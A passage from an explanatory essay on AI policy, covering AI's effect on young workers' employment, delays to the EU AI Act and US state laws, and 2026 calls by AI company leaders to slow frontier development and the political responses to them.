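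Both results can be true. A survey of employed people misses those who were never hired, and a large effect on beginners barely changes an average across all workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 are 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in that fifth amounts to about 0.3% of all employment. This would barely show in national unemployment figures, although it would matter a great deal to a new graduate in computer science.

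### The speed of law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. During the 16-month delay, METR's time horizon would grow 16-fold if it doubled every four months, or about fivefold if it doubled every seven.

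A failure to see AI coming does not fully explain this. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators added them during the negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. Legislators can also act faster on a narrow, widely recognised problem. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

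American states have long gaps between passing a law and applying it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audits in Illinois start in 2028. In Britain, the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

Even when AI laws come late, some older rules already apply. A doctor who relies on a chatbot is still liable for malpractice, and Narayanan and Kapoor count such rules among the reasons that adoption is slow. These rules work best where a professional is responsible for the result, and are much less useful against an accident inside an AI company, where there may be no such professional to hold liable.

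### Calls for more time

In 2026 some people who build AI asked for its progress to slow. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, who had hoped the year before to pass through superintelligence "uneventfully", agreed and promised OpenAI would do the same.

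The companies could act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and according to *The Wall Street Journal* it shelved a model planned for October. But a company can drop a voluntary limit just as quickly. Earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge described this competitive pressure in 1993, and it is why Amodei's second and third steps matter more than the first.

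President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue, with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

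Others opposed a slowdown for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that if AI proved to be normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse, for example by increasing inequality. They preferred resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb and repair many kinds of harm without predicting which will occur. That also takes time, and they expect society to have decades for it.
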